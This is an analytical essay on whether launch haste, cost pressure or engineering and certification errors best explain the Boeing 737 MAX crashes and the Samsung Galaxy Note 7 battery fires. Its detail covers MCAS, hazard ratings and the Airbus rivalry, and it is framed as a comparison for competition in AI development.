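# Launch pressure and safety in the Boeing 737 MAX and Samsung Galaxy Note 7 failures, and their use as comparisons for AI

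## The two failures and the competing explanations

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Samsung Galaxy Note 7 is a large smartphone that went on sale in August 2016. Samsung discontinued it less than two months later, after batteries caught fire in the original phones and then in their replacements. Boeing built the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and Samsung wanted the Note 7 to take customers from Apple's iPhone. Many accounts therefore treat the two failures as lessons about rushing, and the same lesson now appears in arguments about competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Other accounts blame cost-cutting, or plain errors by engineers and the people who were supposed to check their work, so it is not obvious that rushing is the right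 lesson.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus launched the A320neo ("new engine option") in December 2010, promising airlines up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency from its new engines. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report on an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On 30 August 2011 Boeing's board approved a 737 with new engines instead. Boeing (2011) announced commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines, with deliveries to begin in 2017, and forecast that the aircraft would burn 4 percent less fuel than the A320neo. HeraldNet reported that Airbus already had more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo.

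The larger engines made the aircraft more likely to pitch upward in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without pilot input. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first MAX model on 8 March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that changed the procedures in the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. In both accidents a false sensor reading had repeatedly activated MCAS. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The MAX was still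 out of service in September 2020, when the Committee published its findings.

In 2017, the FAA granted the 737 MAX an amended type certificate. A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A new design needs a new certificate and must meet the latest safety regulations, but a manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate. The resulting aircraft is called a derivative. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967.

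A US regulation called the Changed Product Rule governs the approval of derivative aircraft. In principle, the parts that the manufacturer changes, and any others the change affects, must meet current requirements. The manufacturer may ask to use an older requirement where the current one would add little safety or be impractical, and nobody has to reassess unaffected parts. The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of rules ranging in date from 1967 to the year of Boeing's application, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had set up that review after the crashes, with members from NASA, its own staff and nine other aviation authorities.

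A derivative can differ substantially from the aircraft it is based on. In a paper filed with the FAA in 2012, Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous generation of 737, and the FAA judged the new model a significant change to the product as a whole. Developing a derivative still spared Boeing the time and expense of starting from nothing, and it kept the aircraft familiar to pilots who already flew the 737. A company would choose this route whether it was in a hurry or only careful with money, which is one reason the choice alone proves little about motive.

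### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in ten markets, including South Korea and the United States, two weeks after it went on sale. Toh (2016), in *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple*, noted that the timing was awkward because Apple was about to launch new iPhones that month. Samsung blamed a manufacturing fault at one battery supplier and offered customers new phones with batteries from another. The formal US recall followed on 15 September and covered about 1 million phones.

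After replacement phones began to burn, Samsung stopped production, sales and exchanges on 10 October, according to Samsung (2016). Three days later, the US recall was expanded to every Note 7 in the country, about 1.9 million phones. *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), a notice from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator for household goods, lists 96 reports of overheating in the United States, 23 of them new since the September recall. It also lists 13 reports of burns, 47 of property damage and no deaths. The recall covered 3.1 million phones worldwide, and Samsung put the cost at $5.3 billion, according to AFP's *Samsung blames Galaxy Note 7 fires on faulty batteries* (2017).

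In Seoul on 23 January 2017, Samsung said that the batteries had caused the fires and that the two suppliers' batteries had failed for different reasons. About 700 of its researchers and engineers had tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. Samsung had also brought in three outside firms, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, to examine different parts of the problem (Samsung, 2017). Koh Dong-jin, the head of Samsung's mobile business, declined to blame the suppliers and said Samsung had failed to verify the safety and quality of the parts it used.

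A lithium-ion cell has a positive and a negative electrode, and lithium ions travel between them as the cell charges and discharges. AnandTech's *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* describes the Note 7's electrodes as long strips of foil with an insulating strip, the separator, between them. The battery makers wound these layers into a roll and enclosed it in a soft pouch. The separator must let ions through while keeping the electrodes apart. If the electrodes touch, they short-circuit, and current rushes through the point of contact and heats it. In a highly charged cell this can start thermal runaway, in which the hot materials react and give off more heat, which speeds up the reactions until the cell catches fire.

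Exponent's engineers called the two suppliers Manufacturer A and Manufacturer B. White (2017), in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*, attributed the failures of Manufacturer A's cells to a cramped pouch that damaged the negative electrode, and the failures of Manufacturer B's cells to poorly controlled welds that could reach the opposite electrode.

### Safety margins

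A safety margin is the distance between normal operation and failure. It can be spare space, a duplicate part, time for testing, or time for a person to notice a problem and react. Manufacturer A's cells lacked spare space because the pouch was too small for the electrodes. White reported damage in every such cell that Samsung and Exponent examined. Most of the phones did not burn, so a damaged cell could evidently work for some time.

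The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MCAS software used only one of them, so a single false signal was enough to activate it. Because the second sensor was already on the aircraft, its price alone cannot explain why the software did not use it.

A thin safety margin is therefore weak evidence of why the designer made it thin. The designer may have wanted to save time or money, or may have misjudged how the system would behave and thought a larger margin unnecessary. The finished product looks the same in each case.

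### Launch, schedule and cost pressure

Much of the dispute over the two failures is about what kind of pressure people were under. Launch pressure here means pressure to bring a product to market by a certain date because a rival has launched one or is about to. (Aircraft makers also use "launch" for the decision to start a programme, years before the first delivery.) The Note 7 is the plainer example. Lee and Lee, in the Bloomberg article *Samsung Exploding Battery Crisis Began With Rush to Beat iPhone*, report that Samsung's managers heard early in 2016 that the next iPhone would have few new features and decided to speed up their own phone. *Samsung Said to Have Hurried Out Galaxy Note 7* (Reisinger, 2016), which summarises the Bloomberg article, says the company set the launch for 3 August, ten days earlier than the year before.

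Schedule pressure is pressure inside a project to meet its planned dates, whether or not a rival is the reason for them. Managers of the MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room counting down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" when he spoke to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, and he agreed that it also served to remind staff of the schedule. The clock is good evidence that dates mattered at Boeing, but not of why those dates were chosen, since large engineering projects have milestones even without a competitor.

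Cost pressure is pressure to spend less or to spare customers an expense, and it can exist even when there is plenty of time. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, the repeat tests that check whether a change to the electronics has broken something that worked before. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did this to lower the cost of the programme. In 2013 managers refused an engineer's request for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed by computer as a check on the measured speed. They refused partly because of the cost and partly because the addition might have obliged airlines to train their pilots in simulators, an expense that a later delivery date would not have reduced. Boeing wanted pilots of the earlier 737 to need no more than Level B training, which takes place on a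 computer or in a classroom.

The three pressures can come from one source. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the financial pressure of competing with the A320neo led Boeing to try to cut costs, stay on schedule and keep the production line moving. *Boeing 737 Max*, a University of Michigan case study (Stubblefield, 2026), likewise does not separate rivalry, speed and profit. This may be accurate history, but it is less helpful for working out what would have prevented the crashes. An extra year would relieve a tight schedule, but it would not remove a promise to customers that rules out the safer design.

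Competition can also cause harm without shortening the development schedule. Tom Kang, an analyst at Counterpoint Technology, told AFP that Samsung had concentrated on innovative design, thinness and battery capacity rather than on safety. A company competing on those features could pursue them too far even if it took its time.

### Three explanations and the evidence for them

According to the haste explanation, Boeing and Samsung worked to deadlines chosen with a rival in mind, which left too little time to find faults that a slower programme would have caught. According to the cost explanation, managers rejected tests, equipment or training to save money, and would have done so even with years to spare. Critics make this argument mainly about Boeing, and little in the published record of the Note 7 bears on it. A third explanation attributes the failures mainly to mistakes in design, manufacture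 and safety analysis, and to the failure of those responsible for checking to notice them. The three explanations are compatible, since a hurried engineer can make a mistake that an underfunded test then misses, but they imply different answers about which change would have helped most.

To establish haste, one would want to find a date that moved because of a competitor, and a test or review that somebody shortened or skipped to meet it. The schedule alone isn't enough, because Boeing said in 2011 that it would deliver the MAX in 2017 and could have met that date either with a comfortable plan or by compromising safety. For cost, the best evidence is a written reason for refusing something, as with the test hours and the airspeed indicator, though one would still have to show that what was refused would have prevented the accidents.

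The explanation also depends on who knew about the fault. If a manager overruled an engineer who had identified it, in order to protect a delivery date, haste explains much of the failure. But if everyone accepted a wrong assumption in good faith, they might not have questioned it even with extra months. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule process for the MAX's flight controls, but that the process did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes. Such a gap would let a fault through whether the programme was fast or slow.

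The Boeing case is better documented than the Note 7 case on all these points. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, including internal Boeing emails and meeting minutes, and conducted two dozen official interviews. One party's staff wrote the conclusions, but readers can check many of them against the documents. The strong evidence for the Note 7 is physical. Exponent (2017) describes its investigation as independent and also as work done on Samsung's behalf, and its findings concern cells, batteries and circuits, not how Samsung chose its launch date.

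The evidence about the date comes mostly from the press, and it is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Lee and Lee, Reisinger, and MacRumors (2016) all rest on the same Bloomberg reporting from unnamed sources. In the MacRumors account, a supplier recalls Samsung employees sleeping at the office to save commuting time. Toh has separate material, including a comment about "a very tight schedule" that an unnamed Samsung executive made before the recall. The outside experts in Toh's article say only that Samsung "might" have over-exerted itself and that incomplete testing was "possible", and they spoke more than four months before anyone published the cause of the fires. Samsung declined to tell Bloomberg whether it had moved any deadlines, and said that it releases products only after proper testing.

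## The view that engineering assumptions and certification failed at Boeing

On this view, the two crashes could have happened even if Airbus had never launched the A320neo and Boeing had taken its time re-engining the 737, because they followed from mistaken beliefs that engineers could have held just as easily in a slow programme. Boeing's engineers believed for years that a pilot would correct an unwanted MCAS command within about four seconds, and that repeated commands were no worse than one. The first belief came from FAA guidance, and most of the people who checked the work shared it.

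### How MCAS worked and how it changed

The 737 sits low to the ground. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the runway by only 17 inches, so the MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft behaved at high angles of attack. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift.

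One certification test is the wind-up turn, a tight turn at high speed in which the pilot pulls the control column further and further back. The column's resistance should change smoothly. On the MAX it slackened as the pilot pulled, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing first considered vortex generators, small metal vanes on the wing. These did not solve the problem, so the company turned to software.

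MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally move the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. For quicker changes of pitch, they use the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how heavy the column felt, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review considered a new use that the regulations had never accounted for.

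In its first form MCAS acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force on the aircraft were high, a combination an airliner carrying passengers would hardly ever experience. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, the programme's leaders approved a version that could act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The limit was higher because a stabilizer has less effect in slower air. A slow approach to a stall involves no unusual G-force, so the new version could not require it. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a high angle-of-attack reading was now enough to activate MCAS.

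The reading came from one sensor, the left on one flight and the right on the next. If that sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2020) explained that when a pilot used the electric trim switch to raise the nose, releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer by another fixed amount, regardless of the stabilizer's position. Unless the pilot had fully reversed the previous movement, the movements added up until the elevator could no longer hold the nose up. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that two activations with no response from the pilot made the column too heavy to move.

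Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS on the MAX as new, partly because the tanker already had it. Since the safeguards already existed, a lack of time to invent them cannot explain why the MAX lacked them, although adapting them to a different aircraft would have taken some work.

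### Hazard classes and the single sensor

Aircraft designers rate each possible fault by how bad its effects would be. The rating determines how rare the fault must be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | A clear reduction in safety margins | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
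| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) |

Under a further rule, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous in extreme manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn. Neither rating was catastrophic, so the rule did not apply and Boeing could use one sensor.

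The numerical target for the hazardous case was also easier to meet than it looks. Boeing assumed that an aircraft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in that extreme part of its operating range, and multiplied this by the chance of a system fault:

P(system fault) × P(extreme flight) ≤ 10⁻⁷

With the second term at 10⁻³, the system could fail once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for calculating safety. Applying that figure also makes sense only if the fault causes harm in extreme flight, but on both accident flights MCAS activated in the first minutes after an ordinary take-off.

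Boeing had a separate analysis of combined failures, which might have caught the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, its engineers had studied only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. They had already rated that case catastrophic, and adding MCAS could not make the rating worse, so they did not update the analysis. Both aircraft crashed in a milder case, in which one sensor was faulty and the other still worked.

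In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS countering his attempts to trim the aircraft, and an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting on 22 June concluded that other systems would react to such a failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that MCAS did not need to be redesigned. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told congressional staff that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

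These exchanges look more like a mistake than like managers overruling a warning, since the colleague who gave the wrong answer apparently believed it. But checking the design would have revealed the right answer, and a team with more time might have checked.

### The four-second assumption

The hazard ratings depended on how pilots would respond. FAA guidance for flight tests often allows a pilot one second to recognize a fault and another three before starting to correct it. The guidance was for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong, but Boeing used it to predict how airline crews would react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. If the pilot did not respond, the stabilizer would move the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.

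Boeing already had a reason to doubt its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. On 1 November 2012, an engineer described recent simulator tests in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One Boeing pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the condition catastrophic. The engineer asked whether pilots who had been taught about MCAS would react quickly enough to justify the hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not. Boeing kept the hazardous rating. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design's reliance on a single sensor.

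One slow reaction is a small sample, and these tests took place more than three years before Boeing enlarged MCAS's authority. But Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had given it to the FAA. It is harder to call the assumption innocent when Boeing's engineers had evidence against it.

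The Joint Authorities Technical Review also could not find any studies that supported the official guidance. The three-second figure dated back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events that the pilots expected.

Boeing also tested the fault without most of its symptoms. A false angle-of-attack reading can set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and can make the airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays wrong. The crew must then notice the stabilizer moving while dealing with several other alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was concerned that the crews' responses in the two accidents did not match what Boeing had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described "a gap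 between the assumptions" and what the crews had experienced.

An extra year might not have closed this gap. As long as the FAA accepted the four-second assumption, an engineer with plenty of time could have used it and passed the same review.

### How certification missed the problem

The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect them, so the Changed Product Rule did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect a change, and gave the sensors' effect on MCAS as its example.

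The same review found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread its description across several documents, many of them revised from 737 NG papers. Boeing and the FAA produced 88 issue papers to settle how the MAX would meet the rules, but none was specifically about MCAS. Boeing's safety assessment stopped at revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds and the FAA certified revision E, but the reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of either. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds needed no new assessment.

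Boeing responds that it told the FAA about the low-speed version of MCAS many times, and that FAA staff saw it working during flight tests. This may well be true, but the reviewers thought the information had reached disconnected groups within the FAA, in pieces too small for any of them to see what the system could do.

Boeing was partly responsible for that confusion, and some of it was deliberate. In 2013 a group of its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. According to the minutes, emphasizing a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The description was technically accurate, since Speed Trim did include MCAS, but choosing it to avoid scrutiny is hard to call an engineering mistake.

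The FAA also relied on delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's employees do approval work on the agency's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work. Boeing's delegated organization had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

The FAA at first kept control of two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS. It handed approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS, though it did not consider delegation unsafe in itself.

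The Boeing employees who do this work, called authorized representatives, have to protect the FAA's interests while Boeing pays their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. The survey measured their perceptions and does not show that any of them approved something unsafe. The FAA also made a formal finding about undue pressure, based on its interviews with representatives. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorized representative. Neither the engineer nor Boeing told the FAA about the concern, because no regulation specifically required them to.

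### Maintenance, pilots and the accident reports

Indonesia's accident investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019 and listed nine contributing factors. Five concern the aircraft's design and certification:

- Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidance but were wrong.
- Because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the other alarms, Boeing and the FAA accepted a single sensor.
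- The single sensor left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
- The manuals and training did not cover MCAS.
- An alert that should have shown that the two sensors disagreed did not work.

Two more factors concern the sensor. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly and failed to notice, and the investigators could not establish that the airline's mechanics had tested it properly when they installed it. The eighth factor is that the crew of the previous flight left the continuous stick shaker and their use of the runaway stabilizer checklist out of their record of the problems. The last is that the accident crew did not manage the alarms, the repeated activations and the radio calls effectively. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses in flying and communication that had already appeared in training.

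The omission from the manuals dates to 30 March 2016, when Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The programme's leaders had approved the more powerful version of MCAS hours earlier. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about the redesign, and congressional investigators could not determine whether the technical pilot knew.

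The problem with the AOA Disagree alert began as an ordinary software mistake. The alert should appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, and Boeing intended it to be standard on every MAX. In July 2015 the software supplier, now Collins Aerospace, fixed a fault in a different warning. The fix made AOA Disagree work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which fewer than 20 percent had. Boeing tested and accepted the new software without noticing the mistake.

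When Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, it postponed the repair until 2020 and did not tell the airlines. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, but a working alert could still have pointed Lion Air's mechanics to the bad sensor. The MAX was already in service by August 2017, so the pressure to launch it cannot explain why Boeing did not tell the airlines.

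People who put more weight on the pilots' actions can point out that the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed, and that the earlier crew landed safely after using the switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer trim. Before the Ethiopian crash, pilots also had the FAA's emergency directive, which described the procedure.

Investigators openly disagreed about the crew's role in the Ethiopian crash. In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators gave the most probable cause as repeated MCAS commands after a false sensor reading, and attributed the false reading to electrical problems in the aircraft. The US investigators objected that the sensor had more likely hit something after take-off, probably a bird, and that the report did not adequately address the crew's performance. The French investigators made a similar complaint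 about the report's treatment of the crew, including its actions before MCAS first activated. One issue was that the pilots left the engines at high thrust. The manual wheel that moves the stabilizer is harder to turn at higher speeds. Neither the US nor the French investigators denied that MCAS had contributed to the crash.

These are fair criticisms, and a better repair or a more effective crew might have prevented either accident. But they are a weaker defence of the design, because Boeing had chosen to rely on a quick and correct response from the crew, and it sold the MAX around the world. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that US airlines needed pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, which some other countries did not require. If a design is safe only with an unusually capable crew, its assumption about crews is one of its faults. The NTSB stated that it did not analyse the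 pilots' actions in its 2019 recommendations.

### Why the reviewers had so little time and independence

Failures in engineering assumptions and certification may explain how the flaw got through, but not why the people reviewing the aircraft had so little time or independence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received important hazard information much too late to influence the design of MCAS. It also found inconsistencies and spelling mistakes in some issue papers, and suggested that these could indicate a hurried process. The FAA's Boeing office had two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness work.

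Competition with Airbus did not create all of these conditions. The FAA was already overseeing Boeing's delegated organization in 2009, before Airbus launched the A320neo. But a tight delivery schedule can also lead the FAA to delegate more of its reviews, which makes them less independent. In June 2019 an FAA employee objected that managers were delegating a safety assessment for the Boeing 787 because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule". If the same thing happened on the MAX, schedule pressure removed some of the people most likely to question the engineers' mistaken assumptions.

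## The view that Airbus forced Boeing into haste

The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the schedule pressure on the MAX to Airbus. It said Boeing's executives gave up plans for a new aircraft because they feared losing customers to the A320neo, and that the programme they chose instead had an aggressive schedule for both design and production. The majority put production pressure first among the five themes of its investigation and reported several cases in which efforts to cut costs or protect the schedule had endangered passengers. There is good evidence that Airbus changed Boeing's plans in 2011. It is harder to show that haste then damaged the design, partly because some of the most alarming messages date from 2018, a year after the FAA certified the aircraft.

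### How Boeing came to re-engine the 737

Boeing had been considering a new design to replace the 737 since about 2005. Under a plan called Yellowstone, the 787 would enter service in 2008, a new aircraft of the 737's size would follow five or six years later, and a replacement for the 777 would come last. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site that compiled a timeline after the crashes, reports that the 787 cost $32 billion to develop against a budget of $8 billion. It first carried airline passengers in October 2011, more than three years late. In AirInsight's view, the overrun used up the money for all three aircraft. Airbus had an easier task, because the A320 stood high enough off the ground to take larger engines, and Airbus could re-engine it for about €1 billion.

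At first Boeing did not seem worried. On 14 January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees that he didn't think Boeing would re-engine the 737, because the business case was hard to make. He thought Boeing should probably build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade instead. *Race that set Boeing on crash course*, a New York Times report by Gelles, Kitroeff and colleagues (2019), drew on a recording of the meeting. Albaugh also predicted trouble for Airbus, saying that bigger engines meant "a design change that will ripple through the airplane". The bigger engines on the MAX did lead to other design changes, including MCAS.

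That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called his counterpart at Boeing, James McNerney. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, and Arpey reportedly said the airline was close to ordering hundreds of jets from Airbus. According to Gelles and colleagues, Boeing then dropped its plan for a new aircraft, which would have taken a decade, and promised an updated 737 in six years. The House Committee gives the same account but takes it from their newspaper, so it is not a second source for the call.

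The public events fit this view well. At the 2011 Paris Air Show, Airbus took orders for 730 aircraft. On 20 July, American Airlines announced that it would buy 260 jets from Airbus, including 130 A320neos, and 200 from Boeing. The Air Current points out that 100 of the Boeing jets were re-engined 737s, a model Boeing had neither launched nor named. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing still had to settle the aircraft's configuration and get its board's approval, and that Albaugh expected to launch the programme in the autumn.

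The board approved the 737 MAX on 30 August, before Boeing had decided on the size of its engines. According to CAPA - Centre for Aviation's *Boeing launches 737 MAX with 496 commitments* (2011), Boeing and the engine maker were considering fans of 66 to 68 inches, compared with 61 on the existing 737, and had only "tentatively" scheduled deliveries from 2017. In January Albaugh had told employees that every customer he spoke to struggled to see the sense in a re-engined aircraft, but in its August press release Boeing said customers were "expressing overwhelming acceptance" of one.

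Sash Tusa, an analyst at Agency Partners, thought Boeing had launched the programme "in a panic" (Gulf Times, *Boeing 737 crashes raise tough questions on aircraft automation*). This may go too far. Thomas (2019), in *Boeing did not rush 737 MAX design*, says that Boeing had begun comparing a re-engined 737 with an all-new design a year before the launch, so it was already considering the idea when Arpey called. But Boeing sold a hundred aircraft before its board had agreed to build them, which few companies do, and it is hard to see why it would have done so without competition from Airbus.

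### Why not a new aircraft?

Albaugh gave reporters a different reason in July 2011. He said the technology for a new aircraft was ready, but the "production system is not understood", and customers wanted certainty about delivery dates. He had also said that Boeing could not build a robust supplier base in time to produce a new aircraft in the numbers airlines would need. Australian Aviation's *Boeing to re-engine 737, pushes new narrowbody back* (2011) reported that analysts expected the new design to slip from 2019 to around 2025.

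This objection was serious because Boeing was already building more than 30 of the old 737s a month, and its latest attempt at a new production system, for the 787, had gone badly. The objection was also about time, since airlines unwilling to wait for Boeing could buy from Airbus.

Boeing also had a financial reason to update the 737 rather than replace it. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the Teal Group, estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. A saving of $7 billion would tempt even a company with no rival. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) quotes the aviation author John Newhouse, who wrote that a decision to build a new large airliner warns directors and shareholders of "impending deficits, big ones". A former senior Boeing official told Gelles and colleagues that updating the 737 promised to save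 time, effort and money, which is consistent with both competitive pressure and cost as explanations.

The order of events helps to separate them. Re-engining was presumably just as cheap in January, when Albaugh still preferred a new aircraft, but by July an important customer was leaving. Boeing later said that timing "was clearly a strong factor" in the decision. There is therefore a good case that launch pressure determined which aircraft Boeing built. But a re-engined aircraft needs less work than a new one, so the choice might have given Boeing's engineers an easier schedule. Whether it did depends on how the programme ran after 2011.

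### Signs of hurry before certification

Much of what is known about the early pace comes from current and former employees, some of them anonymous, who spoke to Gelles and colleagues after the second crash. Former employees said managers pushed engineers to submit drawings and designs at about twice the normal rate. A designer on the flight controls team recalled that the group "at times" produced 16 drawings a week, double the usual number. About six months after the launch, engineers were already documenting how the MAX would differ from the previous 737. One of them considered this a fast turnaround and said, "It was go, go, go." When someone left the project, managers quickly pulled in a replacement from another department. Rick Ludtke, who helped design the cockpit and had spent 19 years at Boeing, called the programme a more intense "pressure cooker" than any he had known.

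A technician who assembled the MAX's wiring said that rushed designers gave him sloppy blueprints in the first months, and that he was told somebody would clean up the instructions later. In 2019 his assembly designs still left out details such as which tools to use on a certain wire, and he thought that kind of mistake could lead to a faulty connection.

These employees were recalling a busy period, and they also said they had finished the project confident in the aircraft's safety because they trusted Boeing's internal checks. The flight controls team was close to the part of the aircraft that failed, but a team can produce drawings quickly and still analyse hazards carefully. None of these employees described anyone cutting short the safety analysis of MCAS.

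Some of the strain came from Boeing's own 787 rather than from Airbus. When regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 over battery problems, Boeing took engineers from the MAX as needed to help get the 787 flying again, according to AirInsight. The grounding lasted until late April, and Boeing finalized the MAX's configuration that July.

The countdown clocks are better documented, because the managers responsible for them spoke to congressional investigators. The clocks were in the room where the programme's most senior managers held business reviews and technical review boards, so the people judging technical questions had the schedule in front of them. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said the clock went up in 2012 and was "very prevalent to keep everyone on schedule". Keith Leverkuhn said he was the one who wanted the clocks installed, but he took charge of the programme only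 in April 2013, so one of them may have misremembered the date.

Leverkuhn defended the clocks as a way to remind people that they were doing something remarkable. He said that "the value of a day", one of the programme's mantras, meant using time prudently. The team had a schedule to meet, he said, but also had to be thorough, because millions of passengers would fly on the aircraft. This is a reasonable description of how a large project ought to work, but we cannot tell from the clocks whether the MAX programme worked that way.

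The second countdown clock ran out when the MAX first flew in late January 2016. The programme's leaders approved the more powerful, low-speed version of MCAS two months later, so the clocks are not evidence of pressure on that decision, though they are evidence of the atmosphere in which managers worked for several years.

Leverkuhn made a more damaging admission, that managers sometimes rejected proposed changes to the aircraft "due to schedule or cost", or because the function wasn't required. He did not name a change rejected because of the schedule, and the documents give cost and pilot training as the reasons for the best-known rejection, of synthetic airspeed. Boeing also gave Teal restricted stock options when the MAX completed its first flight, to show appreciation for his work. A reward at a milestone may encourage people to reach it quickly, though the House Committee on Transportation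 and Infrastructure did not report that the award depended on meeting a date.

The 2016 survey of Boeing's authorized representatives was also conducted before the MAX was certified. Of those who reported undue pressure, 80 percent had experienced it more than once, which makes it harder to attribute their answers to a single bad manager or a brief bad period.

The events that come closest to linking the rivalry with MCAS took place in the spring and summer of 2016. The A320neo had entered service in January. On 12 May, according to AirInsight, Boeing promised to bring the first MAX delivery forward to the first half of 2017. It had approved the low-speed MCAS six weeks earlier. In June, its engineers discussed what a faulty angle-of-attack reading would do and decided not to redesign the system. A redesign that summer would have threatened the delivery date Boeing had just publicly moved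 up.

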